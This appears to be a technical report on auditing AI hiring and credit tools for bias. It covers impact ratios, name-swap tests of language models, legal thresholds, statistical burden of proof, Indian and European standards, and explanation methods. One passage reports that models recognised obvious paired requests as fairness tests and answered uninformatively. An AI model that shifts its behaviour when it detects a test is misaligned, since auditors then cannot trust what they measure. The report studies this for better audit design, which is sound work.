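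Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, show that this measure compares groups at only one point of the score distribution. In one of their theoretical cases, both groups have an average and median score of 50, but one group's scores are much more spread out. The scoring rates are equal, so the impact ratio is 1. If the standard deviations are 2 and 18 and the recruiter interviews everyone who scores above 60, about 29 per cent of the more spread-out group will get an interview, and almost nobody from the other group will.

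They also obtained data on 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that had trained ten scoring models and used a cut-off of 50. For each model, they compared the impact ratios at the median with those at the company's cut-off, once by sex and once by ethnicity. In four of the 20 comparisons, the two methods gave different results on whether any group's ratio fell below 0.8. In three of the four, a ratio fell below 0.8 only at the company's cut-off. With one model, for example, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the cut-off. In the fourth, a ratio fell below 0.8 only at the median, where the ratio for Asian candidates was just under 0.80, compared with 0.91 at the cut-off.

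Filippi and colleagues propose two replacements. One averages the impact ratio over every possible cut-off, and the other counts the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. Both would catch the theoretical cases, but the average was 0.83 for candidates of two or more ethnicities, so a protocol that relied on it would have missed the disparity this group faced at the cut-off in use. Filippi and colleagues prefer the real cut-off when it is known. These measures are most useful to a seller whose customers will each choose their own cut-off.

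Small differences in wording can reverse the result when many candidates share a score. The city's definition includes only people above the median, while the formula in the critique also includes those exactly on it. In the earlier example, a CV-scoring model rated 100 men and 100 women, and most of them scored exactly the median of 60. Twenty men and ten women scored above 60, so the women's impact ratio is 0.50. Including those on the median gives 80 men and 90 women, and the men now have the lower ratio, 0.89. Language models that rate candidates from 1 to 5 will often produce ties, so a protocol must specify how to count candidates who score exactly the median.

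A protocol must also specify which groups to compare. The Rules of the City of New York's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* require separate results for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for the two combined. The combined results can reveal disparities that the separate ones understate. In the rules' worked example, a tool that scores "culture fit", the impact ratio is 0.82 for women and 0.65 for Asian applicants, but 0.33 for Asian women. An auditor may exclude from the impact ratios any category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, if the summary explains why and still gives the group's numbers. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to drop this exception because it removes some of the groups the law exists to protect, such as Native Americans.

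### Tests that change only the name

In a paired test, the auditor submits matched CVs that differ only in the name or another group signal. This isolates the effect of that signal, which none of the group statistics can do. Economists developed the method to test human recruiters. In a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago, and names typical of white Americans drew 50 per cent more callbacks than names typical of Black Americans. In a 2022 study, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to large American companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points overall, or by 1.6 points after adjustment for employer and occupation.

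The method suits language models well because an auditor can send a model both versions of a CV in separate sessions, thousands of times, at little cost. A human recruiter who receives both may notice. The auditor also needs no record of who was qualified, because the two candidates are given the same qualifications.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied the 2022 design to 14 language models. The study created four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real job advertisements, or 24,024 pairs, and asked each model to answer "yes" or "no" to offering each candidate a telephone interview. The gap is the share of pairs in which only the white-named candidate succeeded, minus the share in which only the Black-named candidate did. For GPT-3.5, released in 2023, it was (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. Of the 13 models released since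 then, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. On sex, GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points. An employer can therefore learn very little about a model from an audit of its predecessor, even if both come from the same company.

Larger differences appear when researchers change the question. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave 2,484 CVs twelve identities each and asked five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, for a salary estimate, a list of suitable jobs and a written recommendation. All five estimated higher average salaries for the male versions, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent, but the job lists differed only slightly in their number of managerial posts. The versions differed in more than the name, since male candidates had descriptions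 such as "decisive" and female ones "empathetic". When Keita and colleagues held those descriptions constant on 300 CVs, the name, title and pronouns alone raised the male estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert.

The result of a bias test depends on how the prompt signals a user's identity as well as on the question asked. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels in 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. Models' responses to Black and white users had a correlation of about 0.98 when the signal was the same, but responses to the same group had a correlation of only about 0.66 when the signal differed. For legal advice from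 GPT-5.2, some signals suggested an advantage for Black users and others a disadvantage. A test that uses only names therefore supports conclusions only about how models respond to names.

The design of the test can also produce effects as large as any bias it finds. Vohra and Ravikiran (*The Audit Decides the Verdict*, 2026) sent 40,726 requests to five more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated, accepted or ranked applicants in hiring, lending and medical triage, and only the applicants' names varied. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, about twice the largest group effect, though the data could not reliably show that it was larger.

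Models also gave uninformative answers when the test was obvious. When they ranked four applications that were identical except for the names, they always declared a tie, and they did the same when the only difference was a hobby. When Vohra and Ravikiran later showed the models these requests and asked what they were for, the models usually described them as tests of fairness or bias. They did so only 2 per cent of the time when applications of varying quality were mixed in. A protocol for paired tests should therefore vary the quality of the applications and the order of the candidates. It should also include a planted bias of known size, to check how small a bias the test can detect. Vohra and Ravikiran's test reliably detected planted disparities of a quarter of a place in the rankings but not of a tenth, so their result is good evidence against large name effects in those five models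 but weak evidence against small ones.

Free text is harder to audit. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly a million CV summaries written by four models. When the candidate's name changed, the facts stayed much the same but the evaluative language varied, mostly at the extremes. An average could easily miss this variation, and a recruiter who reads only the summary would not know that the praise would have been warmer under another name.

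Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, extends the idea to real applicants. The method replaces each person's protected characteristics and close proxies with those of the most favoured group, scores the application again and flags it if the decision changes. On census data, reviewing the method's top-ranked 5 per cent of cases found 55 per cent of the people whose rejection would have become an acceptance, while reviewing cases by group membership found 6 per cent. This is useful to employers with limited time for reviews, but the method can only change proxies that someone has listed. The figures also measure how well it finds decisions that fail its own test, not how many rejections were unlawful.

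A paired test still cannot replace the group measures. The example tool could ignore names and pass every paired test while its impact ratio remained 0.53. The auditor would then have to find out whether the disparity came from real differences in qualifications or from something such as a penalty for career breaks.

### Who should choose the measure

A legislature has the best claim to decide what the audit is for. Equal selection rates and equal error rates distribute jobs and mistakes differently between groups. Choosing between them is a political decision, and voters can remove the legislators who make it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who sell audit software, ask lawmakers to say whether they want proportional outcomes or equal treatment of individuals. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) adds that laws often demand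 fairness without defining it. Suppliers of different parts of a hiring system can then each pursue a different definition, leaving a combined system that satisfies none of them. New York defined its measure, but its experience is the best argument against writing formulas into law. The city first proposed comparing average scores, then switched to the median, and Filippi and colleagues found that both could miss serious disparities.

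Standards bodies are better placed to get the formulas right. A committee can write one procedure for hiring and another for credit, decide how to handle tied scores and which names to use, and revise the text when researchers find a fault. But its members have no mandate to choose between equal outcomes and equal treatment, and they may decline to try. According to *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026), the draft European bias standard has the provider choose and justify a measure for each risk.

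Providers do know things that a committee cannot. Bell and colleagues give the example of a school that predicts which pupils will fail so that it can offer them tutoring. The worst error there is to overlook a pupil who needs help, so a measure designed for hiring could miss the main harm. If a provider has to justify its choice in writing, the authorities can also challenge that justification. But a provider may choose whichever measure its system passes. The provider of the example tool could truthfully report equal error rates without mentioning the 0.53. Napolitano describes a similar defence by Meta. An investigation had found that in France, Facebook showed advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93 per cent of the time, and advertisements for mechanics to women only 6 per cent of the time. Meta replied that its system aimed to reach the people most interested.

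The people a system judges live with its errors, and some will see harms that the other parties overlook. Bell and colleagues think that choosing a measure requires talking to them. Napolitano objects that under the European rules they cannot find out which measure the provider chose, and "people cannot contest what they cannot see". But consulting them may not produce a single measure. In *I think this is fair* (2025), a study of how people assess a credit system, 20 participants used different measures for different characteristics of the applicants, and some cared more about fairness to individuals than about fairness between groups.

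For CV screening, the law should state the aim and a standard should supply the formulas, and applicants' representatives should take part in the drafting. Providers could add measures but not replace the required ones, and the audit report should publish them all. The impact ratio at the employer's actual cut-off is the most practical trigger for further inquiry, because auditors can calculate it from ordinary records. True positive rates and paired tests can then help explain a low ratio. In the example, the employer could defend the ratio of 0.53 by pointing to the equal error rates, but only if it had good evidence that half of group A and a fifth of group B were really qualified.

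## Thresholds, sample sizes and the burden of proof

An impact ratio of 0.53 would worry almost any auditor, but many audits produce ratios much closer to the pass threshold, based on a few dozen applicants. Whether the system passes then depends on how certain the auditor has to be. A protocol that sets a tolerance but no level of certainty therefore has an incomplete pass rule.

### The four-fifths rule

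The warning line of 0.8 comes from American employment guidance. Four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. Under the Guidelines, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, and generally do not if it is more. An audit that adopts only the 0.8 threshold omits two exceptions: a smaller gap can count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers.

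The rule helps agencies decide which employers to look at, but it is not the legal test of discrimination. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms one group. Under a 1991 amendment, a worker must first prove that the practice causes such an impact. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, but the worker can still win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refused to adopt. A tool with a ratio of 0.7 may therefore be lawful, and one with a ratio of 0.9 may still be unlawful, for instance if its designers deliberately deducted points from women.

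The rule also works badly when the decision is a rare penalty. Suppose a welfare agency's fraud model flags 2 per cent of one group for investigation and 10 per cent of another. The favourable outcome is not being flagged, which happens to 98 per cent of the first group and 90 per cent of the second. The impact ratio is therefore 0.92, well above the threshold, although people in the second group are five times as likely to face an investigation.

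In June 2026 the rule lost much of its official support. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises federal agencies on the law, told the EEOC that its interpretations, including the Guidelines, "embrace an unconstitutional reading of Title VII". The main objection, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, is that employers could be liable for unequal outcomes whatever their likely intent, and that this pressured them to discriminate by race.

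The opinion would also shift the burden of proof. In the passages quoted by Religion Clause (2026), selection procedures such as aptitude tests and background checks are presumed to be job-related, and only irrational or arbitrary ones can create liability. The plaintiff must also prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would cause less. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that former agency leaders dispute this, arguing that the Supreme Court has long treated the law's prohibitions on disparate treatment and disparate impact as compatible. They add that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

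The Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring rules for the federal civil service, removed its references to the Guidelines on 31 July. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent its own proposed rescission to the White House for review. The National Law Review gives projected dates of November 2026 for final action and January 2027 for entry into force. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that liability for disparate impact will outlast the Guidelines because it comes from the statute. But a protocol can no longer justify a tolerance of 0.8 simply by citing the Guidelines and needs its own reason for the figure.

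### One ratio and four pass rules

Suppose a screening tool selects 80 of 200 men and 16 of 50 women. The selection rates are 40 and 32 per cent, so the impact ratio is exactly 0.80. If the tool had rejected one more woman, the ratio would have been 0.75.

An auditor can express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. The calculation uses the natural logarithm of the ratio, because a ratio cannot fall below zero but can rise without limit, and the logarithm makes its errors more symmetrical. The standard error, which measures how much the result would typically vary between samples, is:

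√(1/16 − 1/50 + 1/80 − 1/200) = √0.05 = 0.224

The logarithm of 0.80 is −0.223. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives −0.661 and 0.215, which convert back to ratios of about 0.52 and 1.24. The data are therefore compatible with a tool that selects women at about half the rate of men or one that favours women. With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, the standard error falls to 0.071 and the interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.92.

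An audit usually has to support a conclusion about how the tool will treat future applicants. For that purpose, last year's applicants are only a sample, even if the audit covered all of them. An employer might object that such an audit has no sampling error, but that is true only of its description of last year's applicants.

| Pass rule | 250 applicants (0.52 to 1.24) | 2,500 applicants (0.70 to 0.92) |
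|---|---|---|
| Fail if the measured ratio is below 0.80 | Pass | Pass |
| Fail if the whole interval is below 1 | Pass | Fail |
| Fail if the whole interval is below 0.80 | Pass | Pass |
| Pass only if the whole interval is above 0.80 | Fail | Fail |

Failing a tool whenever the whole interval is below 1 amounts to an ordinary significance test. This cannot replace a tolerance, because it tests for any disparity, however small. With 20,000 applicants of each sex, a tool that selected 40 per cent of men and 39 per cent of women would fail, though few people would call that gap a serious harm.

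The last two rows of the table use the same tolerance and the same data, but they give opposite verdicts because they place the burden of proof differently. If someone must show that the tool is biased, the tool passes unless the whole interval is below 0.80. If someone must show that it is acceptable, the tool fails unless the whole interval is above 0.80. More data cannot settle the matter if the measured ratio stays at exactly 0.80, because the interval will always include that value. If 180 of the 500 women in the larger sample had been successful, the ratio would have been 0.90, but the tool still would not have been shown to be acceptable, because the interval would have started at 0.79.

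### Who should carry the burden

Small samples lead to many mistakes, whichever side bears the burden of proof. If a tool that would select 40 per cent of both men and women in the long run is tested on 200 men and 50 women, it has only about a one-in-five chance of being shown acceptable at a tolerance of 0.80. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would take roughly 1,200 men and 300 women. If a tool selects women at half the rate of men, an auditor who has to show from the smaller sample that the ratio of those rates is below 0.80 will succeed only about three times in ten.

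The best argument for requiring proof of acceptability is that uncertainty then counts against the auditee, which gives it a reason to collect good data. If uncertainty counted in its favour, the auditee would gain from keeping few records, not asking applicants for their sex or ethnicity, and supplying the smallest sample the protocol allows. The auditee also decides which data to collect and keep, while rejected applicants usually see only their own result.

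A small employer may never have enough applicants to show that its tool is fair, even if it is. The seller may have thousands of applications from other customers that it could supply. But pooled results can hide a disparity at one employer, especially if customers use different cut-offs, so the audit should still report the employer's own results separately. Paired tests, which need no real applicants, can add evidence about direct effects.

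The burden of proof should also depend on what the verdict is used for. A court should require evidence of discrimination before ordering an employer to pay damages for it, but a regulator deciding whether an employer may start using a tool on thousands of people can reasonably ask for evidence that the tool is acceptable. A protocol could serve both by allowing three results: shown acceptable, shown unacceptable, and not established. Because "not established" would otherwise amount to a pass in practice, the protocol would have to specify what follows from it, such as a limited period of use while the employer collects more data.

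The protocol should also require auditees to report every test they commission. A tool whose true ratio is exactly 0.80 has about a 2.5 per cent chance of being wrongly shown acceptable in one test. If its owner can commission 20 tests on separate samples and publish only the best result, the chance rises to about 40 per cent.

### Small groups and many comparisons

One decision can reverse the result for a small group. If the most-selected group has a rate of 40 per cent and another group has ten applicants, selecting four of them gives a ratio of 1, and selecting three gives 0.75. A tool that gave each of the ten a 40 per cent chance of selection would still select three or fewer, and so fall below the four-fifths threshold, about 38 per cent of the time. If it selected none, the usual confidence interval could not be calculated, because zero has no logarithm, so the protocol must name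 another method for that case.

Small groups can also distort the results of large ones, because the impact ratio uses the highest selection rate as its reference. In the same example, the tool would select at least six of the ten about 17 per cent of the time. The small group's rate would then be at least 60 per cent, and a large group with a rate of 40 per cent would have a ratio of at most 0.67. A protocol can avoid this by requiring a minimum size for the reference group or naming the reference group before the test.

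Intersecting groups are smaller still. New York allows audits to exclude categories that make up less than 2 per cent of the data, but this removes only the smallest. In a pool of 2,500 applicants, a group of 2 per cent has 50 members, as many as there were women in the first example, where the interval ran from 0.52 to 1.24.

Combining two sexes with seven ethnic categories gives 14 groups, so an auditor compares 13 of them with the one that has the highest rate. If each comparison has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49 per cent. Comparisons with a shared reference group are not fully independent, so the real figure will differ, but the problem remains. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent by the number of comparisons. This widens the intervals, so the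 auditor would miss more real disparities. With 13 comparisons, the interval for 16 of 50 women against 80 of 200 men would run from about 0.42 to 1.53.

This problem changes if the burden of proof is on the auditor to show that the tool is acceptable for every group. More comparisons then make an acceptable tool more likely to fail. A tool with an 80 per cent chance of passing each of 13 independent comparisons has only a 5.5 per cent chance of passing them all. More comparisons do not make a wrongful pass more likely, because the tool must still pass the comparison for any group with an unacceptable ratio on that group's own data.

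A workable protocol would name a few main comparisons to decide the verdict and publish the others with their intervals. If a small group had a low ratio, the auditor would have to investigate further, using paired tests or records from a longer period.

### India's standard and the Nishpaksh trial

India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), a government body that writes telecoms standards, issued TEC 57050:2023 as a common procedure for rating the fairness of AI systems. The standard focuses on data in tables, as Agarwal, Kumar and Nene note in *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (2025). The procedure begins with a questionnaire about the risk of bias, continues with a choice of measures and thresholds, and ends with tests that produce a score. *Nishpaksh* (Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal, 2026) presents an open-source tool that takes a user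 through the whole procedure and produces a report in TEC's certification format.

The tool's questionnaire covers seven areas: the data, the model, the computing pipeline, the user interface, deployment, human oversight and the system as a whole. The user rates each from 1 (very low risk) to 5 (very high). Questions include whether the data inherit past discrimination, whether live data have drifted away from the training data, and whether human reviewers reduce bias or add to it. The questionnaire covers more than any set of selection rates does. However, one sign of high risk is "significant disparate error rates", which nobody can know before the tests at the end of the procedure unless someone has already measured them.

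In its comments on the 2022 draft, nasscom (2023), the Indian software industry's association, identified another risk in the questionnaire, warning that the notes under the checklist could prejudice the auditor. It supported uniform measures but argued that bias differs between sectors, so the draft might not work in all of them without examples and testing in each.

Nishpaksh lets the user choose measures and thresholds to suit the sector, because the risks in recruitment differ from those in healthcare. However, two auditors could choose different thresholds for the same hiring tool. Nishpaksh then calculates the measures and adds 95% intervals using the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the test records and recalculates the result.

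The Bias Index for one protected characteristic is the square root of the average of (M − M′)², where M is the system's result on a measure and M′ is a reference model's result. The Fairness Score is 1 minus the square root of the average squared Bias Index across all the characteristics, so a score of 1 means the system's results match the reference model's.

To try out the tool, Prakash and colleagues trained three simple models on the COMPAS reoffending data. The baseline had constraints meant to equalise selection rates. The other two had no such constraints; one used features related to race and the other used features related to sex. For every measure in the table, zero means parity.

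| Measure | "Fair" baseline | Race-bias model | Gender-bias model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in selection rates | 0.187 | 0.106 | −0.287 |
| Ratio of selection rates, minus 1 | 0.753 | 0.368 | −0.699 |
| Difference in true positive rates | 0.226 | 0.094 | −0.368 |
| Average difference in true and false positive rates | 0.176 | 0.074 | −0.273 |
| Equalized odds | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.273 |

Prakash and colleagues conclude that the baseline is closest to parity, but in their figures the race-bias model is closer on all five measures. The baseline's 0.753 means the privileged group received the favourable prediction 1.75 times as often as the other group, an impact ratio of 0.57. The race-bias model's ratio is 0.73.

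The error matters because the Bias Index treats the baseline as the standard of fairness. On these figures, the formula gives the race-bias model an index of 0.20 and the baseline an index of zero, because the baseline is compared with itself. If the formula measured distance from parity instead, the baseline would have an index of 0.38 and the race-bias model 0.18. A developer could therefore earn a perfect Fairness Score by copying a biased reference model.

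The last row has a smaller discrepancy. The published formula for equalized odds adds the absolute differences in true and false positive rates, which gives 0.352 for the baseline. The table reports half that figure, and its figures for the other two models are also half what the formula gives. Mistakes like this are easy to make in software, and a protocol can catch them by supplying a small dataset with correct answers that every audit tool must reproduce before anyone relies on the tool.

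The trial reports no Fairness Score and no verdict. If the two biased models represent the two characteristics, the formulas give a score of about 0.44, but that number means little without a pass mark. The score also doesn't show how much each metric contributed to it. The ratio of selection rates accounts for about three-quarters of the race-bias model's index, mainly because ratios vary over a wider range than differences do. The trial shows that software can carry out TEC's procedure from start to finish, but gives no evidence that the resulting score separates fair systems from unfair ones.

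### The European draft

The European committee on AI standards has drafted prEN 18283, on concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which a task group of the committee reviewed, the draft covers bias in the data used to develop, train or assess a system, and bias from design choices in the algorithm. The committee's experts examined the draft at a three-day workshop in Delft in January 2026, and it opened for public comment in October. The German standards body DIN lists a November edition in its entry for the project, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

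*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the draft standards on risk management and on datasets both refer normatively to prEN 18283, so following them also involves following its relevant parts.

Napolitano describes the draft's central document, the "bias profile". The provider first identifies the groups at risk, starting from the list in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. It then chooses and justifies a measure for each risk, and fixes the tolerances before testing. The bias profile becomes part of the system's technical documentation. In the tests, the system must be shown to be acceptable, so an uncertain result should not count as a pass.

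| | TEC 57050, as Nishpaksh applies it | prEN 18283 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A questionnaire covering seven areas | The groups at risk |
| Measures | Several, combined into one score | A justified measure for each risk |
| Tolerance | The user chooses it for the sector | The provider fixes it before testing |
| Uncertainty | 95% intervals | The system must be shown acceptable |
| Result | A rating and a certification report | A bias profile in the technical file |

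Fixing the tolerance first prevents a provider from changing it after seeing the results, but the provider can still choose a lenient one. The tool with a ratio of 0.80 and 2,500 applicants, whose interval began at 0.70, cannot be shown acceptable at a tolerance of 0.80, but it would pass if the provider had chosen 0.65 in advance. At a tolerance of 0.50, it would pass even with 250 applicants. The written justification for the tolerance is therefore as important as the number, and someone has to be able to reject it. According to Napolitano, most systems in high-risk areas such as employment and credit do not need an external audit before use. In those cases, the provider would set the tolerance, run the tests and decide whether it had proved its own system acceptable.

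The Charter's list is also difficult to apply because it includes property, birth and political opinion as well as sex, ethnic origin, disability, age and religion. Few employers know their applicants' political opinions, and many should not know them. A provider cannot produce an interval for a group it cannot identify, so every system would fail under a strict burden of proof. However, an exemption for missing data would reward providers for not collecting it. Paired tests can partly solve this problem where a CV can signal the characteristic, for instance by mentioning membership of a political party.

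The draft also requires testing of the data and the system's output, but only recommends testing what happens to people in the real world. The effect of an employer's own cut-off could therefore go untested. The scope is also open to some argument, because the ETUC and DIN entries both define the relevant bias partly by what the provider and deployer intended in their specification of the system. A provider might claim that a penalty for career breaks was a deliberate feature, and so outside the standard, even if it fell mostly on women.

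A more specific standard for hiring could close several of these gaps while keeping the European burden of proof. It could set a tolerance for the impact ratio at the employer's cut-off, which providers could tighten but not loosen, and specify the confidence level, the main comparisons and the minimum sample size. Providers could then no longer pass an audit by choosing a lenient tolerance.

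## Explainability: what can be tested and what cannot

An impact ratio cannot tell a rejected applicant, or the recruiter who has to defend the decision, why the tool turned her down, so developers offer explanations as well. Auditors can usefully test these explanations, for instance by checking whether they change when the model does. For most real systems, though, nobody has a correct explanation to compare them with, so passing these tests is weaker evidence than a count of selected candidates.

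### Transparency, readable models and explanations

Verma and colleagues separate transparency from explainability. Transparency is the availability of information about a system, such as its design, data and the setting in which people use it. An employer could publish all of this and still be unable to explain why one candidate scored 43.

A readable model is simple enough for a person to follow from the inputs to the result. For example, a tool might give 20 points for a relevant degree and 3 for each year of experience, and invite everyone with at least 50 points to an interview. A candidate with a degree and eight years of experience gets 44 points, and anyone can see why she was not invited. Many models are too complex for this, so their developers rely on post hoc explanations, which a separate program produces after the model has given its answer. Such an explanation can describe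 the model incorrectly.

People also need explanations for different reasons. The person affected needs to know whether the decision rested on correct facts, whether to contest it and what would lead to a better result. The operator, such as a recruiter or welfare officer, needs to know when to overrule the system. The auditor needs to know what drives the results across thousands of cases and whether the explanations given to others are accurate. A ranked list of 40 inputs may help the auditor but confuse an applicant, who may accept a short sentence about income even if it is wrong. A protocol should therefore name the audience for each explanation it tests.

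### Dividing the credit between inputs

Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the credit for one output. Many methods do this with Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players.

Suppose that a credit model uses only income and postcode, and gives an applicant a score of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. With neither input known, the score would be 0.5. With income alone it would be 0.6, and with postcode alone 0.3. The Shapley value of an input is its average effect on the score over every order in which the model could receive the inputs:

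| Order | Effect of income | Effect of postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then postcode | 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1 | 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 |
| Postcode, then income | 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0 | −0.3 |

The value for postcode is −0.3 and the value for income is 0. Together they equal the difference between the applicant's score and the starting score of 0.5. Income does affect the score, adding 0.1 when the postcode is unknown and subtracting 0.1 when it is known, but these effects cancel out. A lender who told this applicant that her income played no part would be wrong, even though the values were calculated correctly.

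For a model with d inputs, the Shapley value of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d! × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the model's score when only those inputs are available. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. A model with 20 inputs has more than a million values of v(S), so general-purpose software estimates the result from a sample. SHAP, a popular family of methods, includes both sampled estimates and a fast exact calculation for models built from decision trees. Another popular method, LIME, creates random variations of the application and fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs.

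Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the software has to fill the gap with a baseline, such as the average applicant's value. Suppose a model adds 0.01 to the score for each €1,000 of income, and an applicant earns €30,000. Compared with the average applicant, who earns €25,000, her income contributed +0.05. Compared with the average successful applicant, who earns €40,000, it contributed −0.10. Whether her income counts for or against her therefore depends on the baseline, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

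Correlated inputs cause a problem that matters more in a bias audit. Suppose a model ignores ethnicity and gives 0.6 to everyone in the north of a city and 0.2 to everyone in the south. Half the applicants are in group A and all live in the north, while the other half are in group B and all live in the south. For an applicant from group B, software that fills each gap independently of the known inputs attributes −0.2 to postcode and 0 to ethnicity. Software that fills the gaps with values typical of people who share the known inputs attributes −0.1 to each, because ethnicity alone is enough to predict the score. The first method shows which inputs the model uses and the second shows which inputs carry information about the score, so a lender could pick whichever result looked better.

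*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that every attribution method depends on choices like these. For decision-tree models, it recommends filling gaps independently by default and discussing the alternative when inputs are closely related. That default suits a bias audit because the group measures can already catch the effect of a proxy such as postcode. A protocol must fix the method, the baseline, the treatment of related inputs, the number of samples and the output to explain (the score or the final yes or no). Otherwise, two auditors can obtain opposite explanations of the same decision without either making a mistake.

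### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs, usually the smallest, that would have changed the decision. For example, the candidate with 44 points would have got an interview with two more years of experience. An attribution does not provide this information. If postcode has an attribution of −0.3, moving house would not necessarily raise the score by 0.3, because the attribution compares the applicant with a baseline, not with the same applicant at a different address.

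Counterfactuals are much easier to check than attributions. The auditor submits the changed application and sees whether the decision changes, which takes only black-box access. But a true counterfactual can still be a poor explanation. A lender could tell an applicant that another €3,000 of income would have been enough, without mentioning that a different postcode would have been enough too. A counterfactual may also name a change the applicant cannot make, such as being ten years younger. Which change counts as the smallest depends on how someone weighs, for example, a year of experience against a second degree.

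A protocol should list the inputs that may change, set the scale for comparing changes and require several alternatives for each decision. The auditor should separately test changes to protected characteristics and obvious proxies, because a company has an incentive to leave those out of its letters to applicants. The letters should also say how long the advice holds, because an applicant who spends a year raising her income may find that the lender has replaced the model.

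### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the output. To test this, an auditor usually sets the inputs that the explanation ranks highest to a baseline value and measures how much the score changes. The auditor then repeats this with randomly chosen inputs. If changing the top-ranked inputs affects the score no more than changing the random ones, the explanation fails the test.

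Infidelity is a stricter measure that compares the change an attribution predicts with the change that occurs. In the credit example, removing postcode from the full application raises the score from 0.2 to 0.6, a rise of 0.4, while its Shapley value predicts a rise of 0.3. Removing income raises the score by 0.1, but its Shapley value predicts no change. Removing both raises it by 0.3, as predicted. The infidelity is the average squared error, (0.1² + 0.1² + 0²) ÷ 3, or about 0.007. Even exact Shapley values leave some error, because one number per input cannot describe how two inputs interact. An auditor who removed inputs only in pairs would have found no error, so the protocol must also specify which combinations of inputs to remove.

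A more serious weakness of removal tests is that they can create applications unlike any in the training data. If a test produces an application with a surgeon's salary and a school-leaver's work history, the model's score may change because the combination is strange and not because the removed input was important. Researchers can avoid this by removing the input from the training data, training a new model and measuring how much accuracy it loses. That requires the training data and a lot of computing power, and the result describes the new model instead of the one the employer uses.

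Auditors can come closer to knowing the correct explanation by training a model to rely on a shortcut they have chosen. They add the shortcut to a copy of the training data, for instance by inserting the word "rowing" into the CVs of highly rated candidates. They train a model on the copy, confirm that it relies on the word, and check whether the explanation method ranks the word near the top. Another check, which takes less work, is to replace the model's parameters with random numbers. The explanations should then change substantially. Sarpong and Commey report that guided backpropagation, a method for explaining image models, fails this test. Passing it proves little, since an explanation can depend on the model and still be misleading.

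*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) compared five attribution methods on artificial tasks with a known correct attribution, and then on real income and credit card data. On the real data, the methods performed similarly and none was best throughout. According to Sarpong and Commey, a method that ranks highest on one measure of faithfulness often ranks lowest on another. A protocol therefore cannot yet specify a best method for everyone, but it should require at least two tests of faithfulness and the publication of all their results.

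### Stability and agreement

To test stability, the auditor first explains the same decision 20 times with different random samples, and then again after changes to the applicant's file that are too small to matter, such as €10 of extra income. The ranking of the main inputs should hardly change. Sarpong and Commey describe attacks on neural networks in which a tiny change to an input barely affects the prediction but greatly changes the explanation. Stability is only a minimum requirement, because a method that gave income as the reason for every rejection would be perfectly stable but usually wrong. The test is useful mainly because applicants with nearly identical files and scores should not get contradictory letters.

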